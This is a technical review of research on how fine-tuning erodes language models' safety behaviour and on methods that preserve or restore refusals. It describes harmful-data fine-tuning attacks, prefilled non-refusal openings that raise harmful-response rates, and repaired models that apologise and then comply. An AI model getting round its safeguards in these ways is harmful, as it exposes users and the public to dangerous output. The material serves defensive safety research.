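In Granite Guardian, the internal boundary between harmful and harmless prompts vanished. Hossain and colleagues propose that a guard model stores its knowledge of harm in a few efficient directions, which makes that knowledge easy to destroy. They call this the specialisation hypothesis. The guard's role may also matter. A chat model can use its understanding of harm for many purposes, whereas a guard has only one task, and training it on Alpaca moves it away from that task.

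But the collapse looks too complete to be specific to safety. The distance between the two groups and the similarity to the original model's activations both fell to zero, and all the replies were neither refusals nor answers. A model that had stopped distinguishing between any inputs would produce the same results. Testing whether the model could still distinguish cookery prompts from geography prompts would show whether the collapse was limited to safety.

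The refusal rates are also rough, because they come from only 20 prompts scored by keywords. Each prompt is worth five percentage points, so LlamaGuard's apparent improvement amounts to two prompts. Keyword scoring also suits these models badly, since 90% of LlamaGuard's replies counted as neither refusing nor complying before any fine-tuning. In a larger test of WildGuard, with another guard model as the judge, the attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1%. WildGuard most resembles the chat models because its refusals fell while its separation score held up, although the centres of the two groups moved closer together.

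Hossain and colleagues prevented much of the damage by penalising changes to activations along the directions that separated the two groups. With this penalty, Granite Guardian refused 75% of the harmful prompts after the same training, and WildGuard's attack success rate fell to 3.6%, lower than before fine-tuning.

### Restoring lost refusals

If a fine-tuned model still recognizes harmful requests, its refusals should be easy to restore. Guo and colleagues found that ten safety examples returned the ASR to zero after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and that 50 safety examples were enough after training on 5,000. The repair didn't restore knowledge, and the Llama models trained on 5,000 examples still scored 28% to 33% on MMLU afterward.

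Guo and colleagues could also restore many refusals without training, by starting the model's answer with an apology such as "I'm sorry". This cut the ASR from 59.6% to 2.1% for the Llama model with 10,000 extra safety examples, and from 85.7% to 34.9% for the one with 256, which means the second model often apologised and then complied. They argue that an apology contains no knowledge of harm, so the knowledge must still be in the model.

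That doesn't quite follow, because a model may continue almost any apology with a refusal, whatever the request, and ten refusals in a row could likewise teach it to refuse indiscriminately. A test on harmless requests is missing. If the repaired model still answers those, it must be using some knowledge of harm to distinguish them from harmful ones. The repair could also reduce accuracy. In the models with 10,000 extra safety examples, the score on a set of yes/no questions fell from 66.5% to 55.8% for Llama and from 78.6% to 65.5% for Qwen.

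In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang and colleagues tested how well different single refusals repaired a Llama-2 model that harmful training had left with an ASR of 95.2%. A general refusal about bypassing security checks lowered the ASR to zero, but a refusal about malware left it at 16.4% and one about tailored financial advice at 15.2%. If all refusals ran through one shared link, each example should have repaired the model equally well. Most of the effect still seems to be shared, since even the worst example cut the ASR by more than four-fifths.

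To repair a reasoning model called VibeThinker-3B, Latif and colleagues repeatedly made 30 slightly altered copies of it, scored each copy's answers, and moved the model's weights toward the better-scoring copies. To discourage indiscriminate refusal, the score rewarded helpful answers to harmless requests as well as refusals of harmful ones. With only 30 training prompts, the method reduced unsafe output and largely preserved the model's accuracy in maths. *HyperSafe* (2026) leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a separate network that scores the safety of each prompt.

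### Repair along flat task directions

In *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning*, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape on harmful content largely intact. They correlated the losses on 330 harmful examples before and after fine-tuning. The correlation was above 0.99 for four of six models and at least 0.77 for the other two. On ordinary Alpaca examples, it ranged from −0.06 to 0.51. They also mapped the loss of Llama-3-8B around its weights and compared the pattern of curvature before and after fine-tuning. The pattern changed by 1.46% for harmful content and 20.37% for general data. With LoRA, the changes were much larger, at 12.79% and 71.98%, but still smaller for harmful content.

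The measurements don't establish their claim that safety behaviour survives in a less influential part of weight space. A correlation stays at 1 if the loss falls by the same amount on every example, or if the whole landscape becomes eleven times steeper, so these results are compatible with the sharpening that Guo and colleagues report. The harmful examples are also requests without model answers, which suggests that the loss reflects how well a model predicts the wording of a request more than how it responds. In the same paper, LoRA training on Dolly raised the share of harmful responses from zero to 24.7% for Qwen2.5-7B, even though that model's correlation was 0.994.

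The repair method doesn't depend on that interpretation. It raises the loss on harmful examples while trying to keep the task loss almost constant, using the update

D = H⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and H is the Hessian of the task loss. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks the movement along directions where the task loss is sharp. Suppose that H is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, g is (1, 1), and the fine-tuned model is at a minimum of the task loss. To raise the harmful loss by 0.1, a plain gradient step moves both weights by 0.05 and raises the task loss by 0.126. The corrected step moves them by about 0.001 and 0.099 and raises the task loss by only 0.005.

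Bach and colleagues can't compute H⁻¹ for a whole language model, so they restrict the repair to the LoRA weights and approximate H⁻¹ from about ten measured changes in the gradient. Each of the three rounds takes around seven minutes on one graphics processor.

| Model | Harmful responses: original → fine-tuned → repaired | Task loss: original → fine-tuned → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4% → 25.5% → 3.0% | 1.9 → 1.2 → 1.3 |
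| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% → 24.7% → 1.5% | 3.6 → 1.2 → 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% → 21.4% → 0% | 2.5 → 1.1 → 1.3 |

The repair removed more than 90% of the added harmful responses and reversed roughly 8% to 14% of the improvement in task loss. It also widened the safety basin, raising Qwen's VISAGE score from 21.1 to 56.1.

The restored refusals still depended heavily on their opening words. When Bach and colleagues started Llama-3.1's answers with four words that didn't sound like a refusal, the repaired model gave harmful responses to 63.0% of prompts, compared with 78.4% without the repair. The aligned model had the same weakness before any fine-tuning, giving harmful responses to 47.4% of prompts.

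## How anchoring methods use this geometry

An anchoring method restricts or corrects fine-tuning so that the model keeps its earlier safety behaviour. Some methods remove weight changes in certain directions, while others only penalise them. Others protect patterns in the model's activations, and the simplest methods make training steps smaller or smoother. Developers can combine any of these with careful selection of training examples.

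Most of the published results come from fine-tuning on data that includes harmful examples. A common test trains the model on 1,000 examples, 100 of them openly harmful. Training on harmful examples directly makes the model more compliant, so a method that prevents this may do little about the side effects of training on harmless data such as maths.

### Removing part of the weight change

Safe LoRA (Hsu et al., 2024) corrects the weights once, after training. For each weight matrix, let V be the aligned model's weights minus the base model's, and let Π be the projection onto the subspace that V defines. If the LoRA update ΔW is too dissimilar from its projection ΠΔW, the method replaces ΔW with ΠΔW. This requires the weights of both the base and aligned models, but no data or further training.

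The method assumes that movement within the alignment subspace is safe. Ponkshe and colleagues found that such subspaces amplify both useful and harmful learning, which gives some reason to doubt the assumption.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, start from harmful prompts instead. Their method, GuardSpace, works as follows:

1. Run several hundred harmful prompts through the aligned model. For each weight matrix W, collect the inputs it receives as the columns of a matrix X.
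2. Compute XXᵀ and find the directions in which it is zero, which are the input directions that the harmful prompts never use. Let N be the projection onto those directions, so that NX = 0.
3. Fine-tune with W′ + BAN in place of W. Here B and A are the LoRA matrices, and W′ is W minus the starting value of BAN, so the model is unchanged when training begins.

The term BAN contributes nothing when the input is a column of X, no matter how B and A change. The first layer therefore gives the same output as before on those prompts, so the second layer receives the same input, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

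Suppose a layer has two inputs, and harmful prompts always produce the input (1, 0). N keeps only the second coordinate. If learning the task would change a row of W by (3, 2), GuardSpace changes it by (0, 2), which leaves the output for the harmful input the same. For a task input of (0.6, 0.8), the output changes by 1.6 instead of 3.4, so the model can still learn, but with more restricted updates.

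The guarantee is weaker in practice. If 520 prompts average 20 tokens each, X has more than 10,000 columns, while many of Llama-2-7B's matrices take only 4,096 inputs. XXᵀ therefore probably has no eigenvalues that are exactly zero, and the method has to treat small ones as zero. X also covers the prompts but not the replies, so even an exact projection would preserve only the first token of each answer. That still helps, because refusals depend heavily on their opening words.

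GuardSpace also initializes B and A from the components of W that matter least for harmful prompts, instead of starting B at zero. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on GSM8K, including those for AsFT, a penalty-based method. "Unsafe" is the percentage of answers to new harmful prompts that a moderation classifier flagged.

| Method | Unsafe, 10% harmful data | Maths accuracy, 10% harmful data | Unsafe, clean data | Maths accuracy, clean data |
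|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 2.4% | 13.8% | 2.4% | 13.8% |
| Plain LoRA | 56.0% | 23.8% | 8.8% | 24.6% |
| Safe LoRA | 36.0% | 23.6% | 8.8% | 24.6% |
| AsFT | 14.4% | 26.0% | 2.4% | 23.2% |
| GuardSpace | 3.6% | 28.0% | 2.8% | 26.0% |

GuardSpace's large advantage comes from the mixed data. On clean data, plain LoRA raised the share of unsafe answers by only 6.4 percentage points, and both GuardSpace and AsFT prevented nearly all of that increase. Safe LoRA's results on clean data are identical to plain LoRA's, so its projection apparently changed nothing.

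The accuracy comparison favours GuardSpace because it used adapters of rank 128, while the plain LoRA baseline used rank 8. A fairer comparison is GuardSpace with and without its projector. On the mixed data, removing the projector raised the unsafe share of answers from 3.6% to 52.0%, while accuracy rose only from 28.0% to 28.6%. Starting B at zero instead made much less difference to safety, with 5.2% unsafe answers and 26.2% accuracy. The projector therefore accounts for almost all of the safety benefit and lowers accuracy only slightly on this task.

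The results for Gemma-2-9B are weaker evidence that GuardSpace lets a model learn its task, because plain fine-tuning produced no improvement that GuardSpace could have prevented. The model's maths accuracy was 77.2% before training, 69.8% after plain LoRA and 70.2% after GuardSpace.

### Penalising movement away from a safe region

A penalty lets the weights move in a forbidden direction if the task gains enough from it. *AsFT* adds a penalty to the task loss:

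total loss = task loss + λ‖(I − Π)ΔW‖².

Π projects onto the alignment direction, as in Safe LoRA, so the penalty applies to any part of a weight change outside that direction. The reasoning is that the safety basin is long in the alignment direction and narrow in harmful ones. In three models, the weights could move 13 to 67 times further along the alignment direction than along a harmful direction before safety failed.

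On a news classification task with 10% harmful data, the penalty cut Llama-2's unsafe answers from 17.6% to 4.0%, with accuracy at 84.3%. Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers fell from 73.6% to 15.2%. Values of λ between 0.1 and 10 worked about equally well, and larger ones reduced accuracy. On clean news data, the penalty had almost nothing to prevent, because plain LoRA gave 2.4% unsafe answers, the same as the original model. The penalty gave 1.6%. The clean GSM8K result is better evidence about benign fine-tuning, and the penalty reduced accuracy by 1.4 points in that test.

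The penalty's results are stronger than the geometric argument for it. Almost any two directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular, including the alignment direction and a harmless update. *AsFT* reports an average cosine of 0.00063 between harmful updates and the alignment direction, which is therefore weak evidence that harmful updates differ from harmless ones in this way. If Π keeps only one direction, I − Π keeps nearly all of every update, so the penalty is close to λ‖ΔW‖², which simply discourages the weights from moving far.

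If V is a square matrix with full rank, as the difference between two large square weight matrices usually is, the paper's formula makes Π the identity and the penalty zero. The working method must therefore use some approximation.

In the AsFT paper's ablation, restricting movement outside the alignment direction reduced unsafe answers, while restricting movement along it did not. We would expect the same result if only total distance mattered, because blocking one direction out of billions barely limits how far the weights can move. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether the alignment direction contributes anything, but comparing AsFT with a plain distance penalty of equal strength would.

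The penalty is also zero for movement either way along the alignment direction. It therefore does not discourage moving back toward the base model, even though Poppi and Lukas found that activations drift back toward an earlier training stage during harmless fine-tuning.

For models whose base version isn't public, *AsFT* offers a variant that first trains on harmful data to find a harmful direction and then discourages movement along it. On the mixed news data, this variant cut unsafe answers from 17.6% to 9.6%, about half the relative reduction achieved by the main method.

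AlignGuard-LoRA, which Das, Borah and colleagues introduced in 2025, uses the Fisher matrix to determine which movements to restrict. In its simplest form, a Fisher penalty adds a multiple of the quadratic damage estimate, ½DᵀFD, to the task loss, so it barely penalizes movement in flat directions. Springer and colleagues cite the AlignGuard-LoRA work for the findings that even minor LoRA updates cause alignment drift and that overlap between the fine-tuning and safety data speeds up this drift.

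Curvature coupling can still cause some damage under a penalty. In the earlier two-weight example, the task loss was ½(w − 1)² + 0.5ws and the safety loss was 50s². If we add a penalty of 5s² to the task loss, training settles at w ≈ 1.03 and s ≈ −0.05, where the safety loss is about 0.13. A penalty ten times as strong lowers the safety loss to about 0.0013. The damage is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the penalty's strength, but it never reaches zero because the task loss still pushes s away from zero.

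### Protecting refusal in the activations

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, leave the model's weights frozen and train small modules that edit its activations. Such a module replaces a layer's activation h with h + Δ(h), where Δ(h) is a low-rank function of h. Before training, they find a few directions in the aligned model's activations that mediate refusal. If R is the projection onto those directions, the training objective is

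task loss + λ × average of ‖RΔ(h)‖².

The penalty is averaged over the fine-tuning data, so computing it doesn't require harmful prompts. It can still protect the model's response to them, because a low-rank edit can move activations in only a few directions. If the penalty pushes those directions away from the refusal subspace, the edit avoids that subspace on every prompt. But later layers can still turn an edit that starts outside the refusal subspace into a change inside it.

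The main RefusalGuard experiments used only ten training examples, all harmful. Llama-3.1-8B's ASR on AdvBench was 70.5% after LoRA and 0.85% with RefusalGuard. Other experiments used purely benign data, and their results, shown in the next table, are some of the most relevant evidence on any anchoring method. The ASR columns use AdvBench, and the "most harmful" columns give the share of answers with a top or near-top harmfulness rating.

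| Model and benign data | ASR, LoRA → RefusalGuard | Most harmful, LoRA → RefusalGuard | Task accuracy, LoRA → RefusalGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 42.0% → 5.0% | 48% → 28% | 78.0% → 74.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 36.0% → 3.5% | 42% → 24% | 81.0% → 79.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical questions | 35.0% → 4.0% | 42% → 24% | 79.2% → 77.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, general instructions | 37.0% → 4.8% | 44% → 26% | 82.7% → 80.4% |

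The two safety measures disagree. With RefusalGuard, Llama-3.1-8B refused 96.5% of harmful prompts after GSM8K training, yet 24% of its answers received the highest harmfulness ratings. At least a fifth of the answers must therefore have counted as both refusals and extremely harmful. Some may have opened with an apology and then complied, or one of the judges may have been unreliable. RefusalGuard removed about nine-tenths of the successful attacks, judging by the ASR, but less than half of the most harmful answers, judging by the harmfulness ratings.

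RefusalGuard differs from LoRA both in using a penalty and in editing activations rather than weights, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the penalty's effect. Asif and Amiri isolate it by varying λ in Llama-3.1-8B.

| λ | ASR | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41% | 78.1% |
| 0.01 | 27% | 77.9% |
| 0.05 | 17% | 77.6% |
| 0.1 | 12% | 77.2% |
| 0.2 | 9% | 76.4% |
| 0.5 | 7% | 74.9% |

The original model's ASR was 7%. Setting λ = 0.1 removed 29 of the 34 points that fine-tuning had added and lowered the task score by only 0.9 points. Removing the last five points lowered the task score by another 2.3. This is good evidence that the penalty itself has an effect, at least on the measured ASR.

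### Taking smaller or smoother steps

All of these methods need some estimate of where safety is sensitive. Kim and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper, *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, that poor optimiser settings cause much of the damage, and proposed averaging the model's weights during training. A common way to do this is to keep a second copy of the weights, v, and update it after each step:

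v ← βv + (1 − β)w.

Here w is the current set of weights and β is slightly less than 1. The copy starts at the aligned model and lags behind w, so it usually moves less far. It also smooths out movements that reverse from one batch to the next.

Moving the weights less during fine-tuning can help safety more than it hurts the task. Suppose fine-tuning moves the weights to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped task loss. Stopping halfway along a straight line to that point keeps 75% of the task improvement, but only half of any safety damage from the slope of the safety loss and a quarter of any from its curvature. This doesn't require knowing which directions are sensitive. The advantage would be smaller if most of the damage came early in training.

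Qi and colleagues' results also suggest that learning rate and batch size affect safety. *AsFT* compared its penalty with two methods that add safety-related examples to the training data, and those methods kept unsafe answers rare only within a narrow range of learning rates. LoRA also limits how much the model changes, but Guo and colleagues found that its protection fades with more data.

This makes it hard to judge how much the specialised methods add. If a lower learning rate would have prevented half the damage in a baseline, part of a method's apparent benefit comes from the baseline's higher learning rate. Vishnubhotla and colleagues point out that the papers introducing Safe LoRA and a related method, SaLoRA, differ in which layers they train, the adapter rank, the learning rate, the number of epochs, the harmful prompts and the judge. When Zhang and colleagues tried to reproduce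 SaLoRA in their own setup, it did worse than every other method they tested, and they left it out of their comparison.

A fair test would tune each method, including plain fine-tuning, to reach the same task accuracy and then compare safety.

### Does curvature defeat projection?

Springer and colleagues' argument against projection does not hold for every projection method. They argue that projection gives only temporary protection, because curvature bends the training path back into the sensitive directions. They call this kind of defence a "snapshot solution" and cite GuardSpace as an example.

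Let P be the projection onto a fixed set of safety-sensitive directions in weight space, and let uₖ be the update that the optimiser proposes at step k. If training applies only (I − P)uₖ each time, the displacement after any number of steps is

D = (I − P)(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₖ).

Because P(I − P) = 0, PD is also 0. Curvature can change every proposed update, but projection removes any part that lies in the protected directions. In the two-weight example, s stays at exactly zero while w moves to 1.

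This is consistent with the theorem about curvature-induced drift, which assumes gradient flow without projection. With projection, the path's initial acceleration changes from H_task g_task to (I − P)H_task(I − P)g_task, which has no component in the protected directions.

The projection has to apply to the actual update, which may differ from the gradient. Suppose the protected direction is (2, 1) and the projected gradient is (1, −2), which is perpendicular to it. Adam rescales this gradient, so its first step is proportional to (1, −1), which is not perpendicular to (2, 1). GuardSpace avoids this problem by building its projector into the layer, so the projection applies whatever step the optimiser takes.

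Projection can still fail, for example if the method projects only once, if it protects the wrong directions, or if the sensitive directions rotate as the model changes.

None of the projection methods here projects only the first update, which would leave the model exposed to the drift that Springer and colleagues describe. Safe LoRA projects once, after fine-tuning, so it can remove an unwanted component however that component arose, but it may also remove something the task had come to depend on. Its weak result on the mixed GSM8K data doesn't show that the timing was the problem, because Safe LoRA also uses a different subspace from GuardSpace and leaves some layers unprojected.

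Experiments with GuardSpace show directly that poor estimates matter. When Zhang and colleagues built its projector from 120 harmful prompts, 24.8% of the fine-tuned model's answers were unsafe, compared with 4% to 6% when they used more than 220. The source of the prompts mattered less, and projectors built from three different collections all did better than AsFT. A few hundred prompts therefore seem to cover most of what this test measures, though very different harmful requests might use input directions that the projector does not protect.

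The evidence on whether the refusal subspace turns during fine-tuning is mixed. Asif and Amiri re-estimated the subspace at several points in an ordinary fine-tuning run on Llama-3.1-8B. They measured drift as 1 minus the average cosine of the angles between the old and new subspaces. After 1,000 steps, drift reached 0.31, or about 46 degrees if all the angles are equal, and the attack success rate rose from 7% to 41%. This is a large change, but some of it could come from error in the estimates. Re-estimating the subspace from different prompts without any training would show how much.

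That run also had no anchoring. With RefusalGuard's penalty, which is defined relative to the original subspace throughout training, drift reached only 0.11 and the ASR 12%. Holding the model near its original refusal directions seems to reduce how far those directions turn, so drift measured in unrestricted training overstates the problem for a method that restricts training.

Two other results suggest that a fixed subspace can last long enough to be useful. With GuardSpace's fixed projector, the attack success rate stayed close to its minimum through eight epochs, but without it the rate rose above 20% after six or seven. Hossain and colleagues also computed their directions only once, before training, and their penalty preserved most of Granite Guardian's refusals.

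If GuardSpace's projection is exact, the prompts used to build it also give every layer the same inputs as they did before fine-tuning, so the directions those prompts use can't turn. Any failure has to come from other prompts, the tokens of the reply, or small values that the method treated as zero.

Springer and colleagues acknowledge that a projection could work if it kept following the sensitive directions, so their objection depends on how far those directions turn. However, their fourth-power law assumes that the directions turn only slightly, in which case a fixed projection should prevent most of the damage. If they turn far enough to defeat projection, the law could also fail. None of the experiments uses projection or measures how far the directions turn. To test the objection, researchers could fine-tune a model on harmless data with every update projected, recompute the safety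 Fisher matrix at several checkpoints, and check whether the safety loss rises along directions that the original projection did not block.

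## How much a model can learn while its safety is held fixed

Anchoring methods usually trade some learning for safety. The quadratic approximation can be used to calculate how much the task can improve at most if the safety loss may rise only by a fixed amount. Recent papers set up fine-tuning in a similar way. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) minimises the task loss subject to a cap on the ASR. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) requires a safety score to stay within a small fraction of its starting value. A cap on the safety loss is easier to analyse than either of these constraints because the loss changes smoothly with the weights.

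### The best update under a safety cap

Let b be the direction in which the task loss falls fastest at the aligned weights, so b = −g_task, and let H be the Hessian of the task loss. For a displacement D,

task gain ≈ b·D − ½DᵀHD,

safety cost ≈ ½DᵀFD.

The second formula has no slope term, so it assumes that the aligned model starts at a minimum of the safety loss. Batra and colleagues call the set of displacements under the cap a Fisher ellipsoid. It is longer in directions where the safety loss is flatter.

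To find the best D inside it, put a price μ on safety, meaning the task gain that a developer would give up to avoid one unit of safety loss. The quantity to maximise is then

b·D − ½DᵀHD − μ(½DᵀFD).

At the maximum its slope is zero, so b = HD + μFD, and therefore

D = (H + μF)⁻¹b.

The formula requires the task loss to curve upward in every direction. With μ = 0, it describes ordinary fine-tuning. As μ grows, movement along the sensitive directions shrinks toward zero, and the result approaches what a projection would give. Each value of μ in between gives the best update for some cap.

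Suppose a model has two weights, H is the identity matrix, F is diagonal with entries 0 and 100, and b = (1, 0.5). Free learning moves the weights by (1, 0.5), which gains 0.625 on the task and adds 12.5 to the safety loss. Projection blocks the second weight, so the weights move by (1, 0). The task gain is then 0.5, or 80% of the gain from free learning, and the safety loss doesn't change. A penalty with μ = 0.1 moves the weights by about (1, 0.045), which gains 0.52 on the task and adds 0.10 to the safety loss.

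Suppose a different task has b = (0.5, 1). Free learning again gains 0.625, but projection gains only 0.125, or 20% as much. The table gives the largest possible share of each task's gain under various caps.

| Cap on added safety loss | Gain kept, b = (1, 0.5) | Gain kept, b = (0.5, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 83% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 87% | 35% |
| 2 | 93% | 49% |
| 12.5 | 100% | 80% |
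| 50 | 100% | 100% |

Most of the safety loss comes from the last part of the learning. On the first task, giving up 7% of the gain cuts the safety loss from 12.5 to 2. A developer who can tolerate a very small safety loss gains noticeably more than with exact projection, because the extra gain grows with the square root of the cap on that loss.

Both tasks have the same single sensitive direction. The share of the task gain that lies in sensitive directions limits learning, and the number of those directions matters only insofar as it changes that share. A thousand directions out of seven billion could hold almost none of the gain or most of it. *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) reports something similar for LoRA, finding that the adapter's rank affects forgetting only when the old and new tasks use similar subspaces, and that methods for forcing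 the subspaces apart help little when the subspaces are already nearly perpendicular.

A direction's share of the gain can also differ greatly from its share of the gradient. If H is diagonal, the gain available along each weight is b²/2h, where h is the task curvature along it. With b = (1, 0.1) and task curvatures of 1 and 0.01, the second weight holds only 1% of the gradient's squared length but half of the gain, because the task loss is so flat along it that the weight can move a long way before the loss stops falling. If that weight were the sensitive one, projection would remove half the learning, even though judging by first-order overlap would lead us to expect almost no loss.

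*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) derives a related limit for activations instead of weights. It defines the tax rate as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the directions that matter for capabilities. If the activations can move a total distance B, and one capability lies at an angle α to safety, then safety can improve by at most B sin α without changing the capability. The geometry is symmetrical, so the same limit applies to learning with safety unchanged. For b = (1, 0.5), the angle to the sensitive direction is about 63 degrees, and the limit is 89% of the unrestricted gain, compared with 80% in the quadratic model. The figures differ because Young fixes the total distance, so the activations can move all of it in the free direction. In the quadratic model, moving further in that direction would overshoot the task's optimum.

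Squaring the projection also removes its sign, so the tax rate is the same at α = 0 and α = 180 degrees. Young describes α = 0 as the hardest case, where any gain in safety reduces capability, but under the paper's own formula safety and capability increase equally at that angle and conflict at 180 degrees.

### Capping the loss or the distance

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse two kinds of constraint without relying on a quadratic approximation of safety. One caps the loss on a set of safety examples. The other caps how far the weights may move from the aligned model and needs no safety data.

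The person fine-tuning a model rarely has the original safety data, so the loss constraint uses a substitute, which the paper calls a proxy dataset. Training minimises

task loss + λ × proxy safety loss.

The first theorem gives an upper bound on the safety gap, which is the loss on the original safety data minus the lowest loss any model could reach on it. The bound is a sum of terms, one of which is proportional to 1/λ. The others grow as the proxy prompts and answers differ more from the original ones, so a larger λ can't make up for a bad proxy.

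The other theorem bounds the capability gap, defined in the same way for the task data:

capability gap ≤ λ × Σ D̂(x) KL(μ̂(x), μ_f(x)).

The sum runs over prompts x that appear in both the proxy safety data and the task data. D̂(x) is how often x occurs in the safety data, and the KL divergence measures how much the safety data's answers to x differ from the task data's. Chen, Shen and colleagues call the shared prompts context overlap. If the datasets share no prompts, the bound is zero, and the model can learn the task perfectly whatever the value of λ.

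These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that log-probabilities are bounded. As written, this assumption gives only an upper bound, which always holds because a probability can't exceed 1. The proof needs a lower bound, which limits how unlikely any answer can be, and for long answers that bound must be very large in magnitude. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so at least one possible 100-token answer must have a log-probability below −1,000. With λ = 0.9, the first term of the safety guarantee then exceeds 2,000. This is far more than any loss a real model would show, so the theorem is useful for identifying which factors matter, but its numerical bound isn't informative.

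The second assumption is that, for each of the three sets of target answers, some setting of the weights can reproduce it. The proof of the capability bound needs the stronger assumption that a single setting can give the task answers on every task prompt and the safety answers on every other prompt, because it compares the trained model with a model that does both. When the task and safety data share no prompts, the theorem therefore assumes that the two sets of answers are compatible, which is what it appears to prove.

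It is also an upper bound on the capability gap, so it can't prove that a trade-off is unavoidable. With shared prompts, though, a real conflict is easy to calculate. Suppose a prompt is equally common in both datasets, the task data always answers it, and the safety data always refuses. The best compromise is to refuse with probability λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1 the model refuses half the time and the task loss on that prompt is 0.69 above its minimum. At λ = 9 it refuses 90% of the time and the excess is 2.3. No choice of weights avoids this, because a model can't both answer and refuse the same prompt. (The theorem's bound is infinite here, since the task data never refuses.)

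The distance constraint keeps the weights within ε of the aligned model. If the safety loss changes by at most L per unit of distance in that region, the safety gap grows by at most Lε. This bound uses only the local steepness of the safety loss, so when a model has a few very steep directions, we learn little from it except that ε must be small.

By the matching theorem for capability, training lowers the task loss by at least ‖g_task‖²/(2M), where M is an upper bound on the task loss's curvature in the region. This can't be right when ε, the distance the weights may move, is small, because the formula doesn't contain ε. In the two-weight example, the formula guarantees a gain of at least 0.625, but the largest possible gain when ε = 0.1 is about 0.107. The proof takes a step of length ‖g_task‖/M, which can't exceed ε. When ε is smaller than that, the same argument guarantees a gain of at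 least ½ε‖g_task‖.

A distance cap is wasteful because it limits harmless and harmful movement equally. In the example with b = (1, 0.5), the Fisher penalty kept 83% of the gain while degrading safety by 0.10. Shrinking the whole update until it degrades safety by the same amount gives a displacement of about (0.09, 0.045) and keeps only 17% of the gain.

The experiments are consistent with this picture. Chen, Shen and colleagues trained the base version of Llama-2-7B on Orca, a collection of instructions with answers by GPT-4, which they treated as the safety data. They then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on one of several task datasets under each constraint. The distance penalty kept the Orca loss low, but the model learned less of the new task than it did under the loss constraint.

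Of the proxies they compared, Orca itself preserved the Orca loss best, followed by Alpaca prompts with answers from GPT-4, and then the same prompts with Alpaca's original answers. Only the answers differ between the last two, which is good evidence that similar answers matter. The model also came closer to fully learning a code-editing task than to fully learning Alpaca, whose general instructions resemble Orca's. The researchers attribute this to context overlap, but their theorem counts only identical prompts, and two collections of general instructions may share very few. Interference between similar prompts, through overlapping gradients, is a more likely cause, and the theorem doesn't account for it.

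None of these datasets tests refusals. The experiments measure how well a model retains one set of general instructions while learning another, so they are evidence about forgetting in general. Hsiung and colleagues, who include one of the same researchers, did measure unsafe answers. Their models also stayed somewhat safer when the safety data differed from the later task data.

### Local and global limits

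The two constraints lead to different kinds of limit. A local limit is on how much a model can learn while staying close to its current weights, and a global limit is on what any setting of the weights could achieve. The Fisher calculation, the distance constraint and the guarantee based on the size of the safety basin are all local. The bound based on context overlap is global because it compares the trained model with the best one the architecture could represent.

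The local calculation can greatly underestimate how much a model can learn while staying just as safe. Suppose the safety loss in the example is instead 50s²(1 − s)², where s is the second weight. Its curvature near s = 0 is still 100, so for the task with b = (0.5, 1) the local calculation still allows only 20% of the gain without raising the safety loss. But the safety loss is also zero at s = 1, the best value for the task, so the model could learn the whole task and be just as safe. To get there, it would have to cross a ridge where the safety loss reaches 3.125, so training that enforced a lower cap at every step would never reach s = 1. With more weights, there might also be a way around the ridge.

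Training can fall short of a global limit for other reasons too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the highest reward possible for any output distribution at a given divergence from the original model. In tests on safety and summarisation, sampling several answers and keeping the best one came close to this limit, while the standard reinforcement learning methods PPO and GRPO did not. A poor result from one training method is therefore weak evidence that a better result is impossible.

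Young acknowledges that the analysis is local, but it suggests how to look for a lasting conflict. Young divides the overlap between safety and capabilities into two parts. Incidental overlap arises because a model has to fit many unrelated features into a limited number of dimensions. If the features point in random directions, 100 unrelated capabilities in a 4,096-dimensional layer produce a tax rate of about 2.4%, and a wider layer lowers it. Intrinsic overlap comes from the tasks themselves and doesn't shrink as the layer widens. Young's examples are persuasion, which uses the same understanding of a reader as manipulation, and chemistry, where the knowledge needed for legitimate work can also help someone make a dangerous compound.

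Measuring the overlap in small and large models of the same family would separate the two parts, but Young hasn't done this. Even intrinsic overlap wouldn't always force a trade-off. A model can encode how a compound is made and still refuse to explain it, so overlap in knowledge doesn't imply overlap in the decision whether to answer.

### What tightens the limit

Ponkshe and colleagues found that safety is entangled with general learning, which suggests a hard limit: any method that blocks the safety-sensitive directions would lose some of the task gain. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found this trade-off with Safe LoRA on both Llama models, where it improved safety but lowered task accuracy on all four datasets they compared. Results on Qwen models were less consistent, and for the eight-billion-weight version trained on science questions, Safe LoRA made both safety and accuracy markedly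 worse. A trade-off between the two can't explain losing both, so at least that result reflects a bad choice of subspace.

Tests of SafeAnchor show this tradeoff in more detail. The method estimates the Fisher matrix of the LoRA weights from 500 safety examples, removes most of each task gradient's component along the matrix's leading eigenvectors, and briefly retrains on safety data if safety falls too far. Guo, Wu and Yiu used it to train Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and varied how many eigenvectors it protected. The original model had a safety score of 91.4 and a task score of 38.2. The last column, calculated from their results, gives the improvement in task score as a share of plain LoRA's improvement.

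| Share of Fisher variance protected | Safety score | Task score | Task gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain LoRA) | 43.6 | 62.7 | 100% |
| 80% | 82.8 | 62.0 | 97% |
| 85% | 84.1 | 61.7 | 96% |
| 90% | 85.2 | 61.4 | 95% |
| 95% | 85.9 | 59.8 | 88% |

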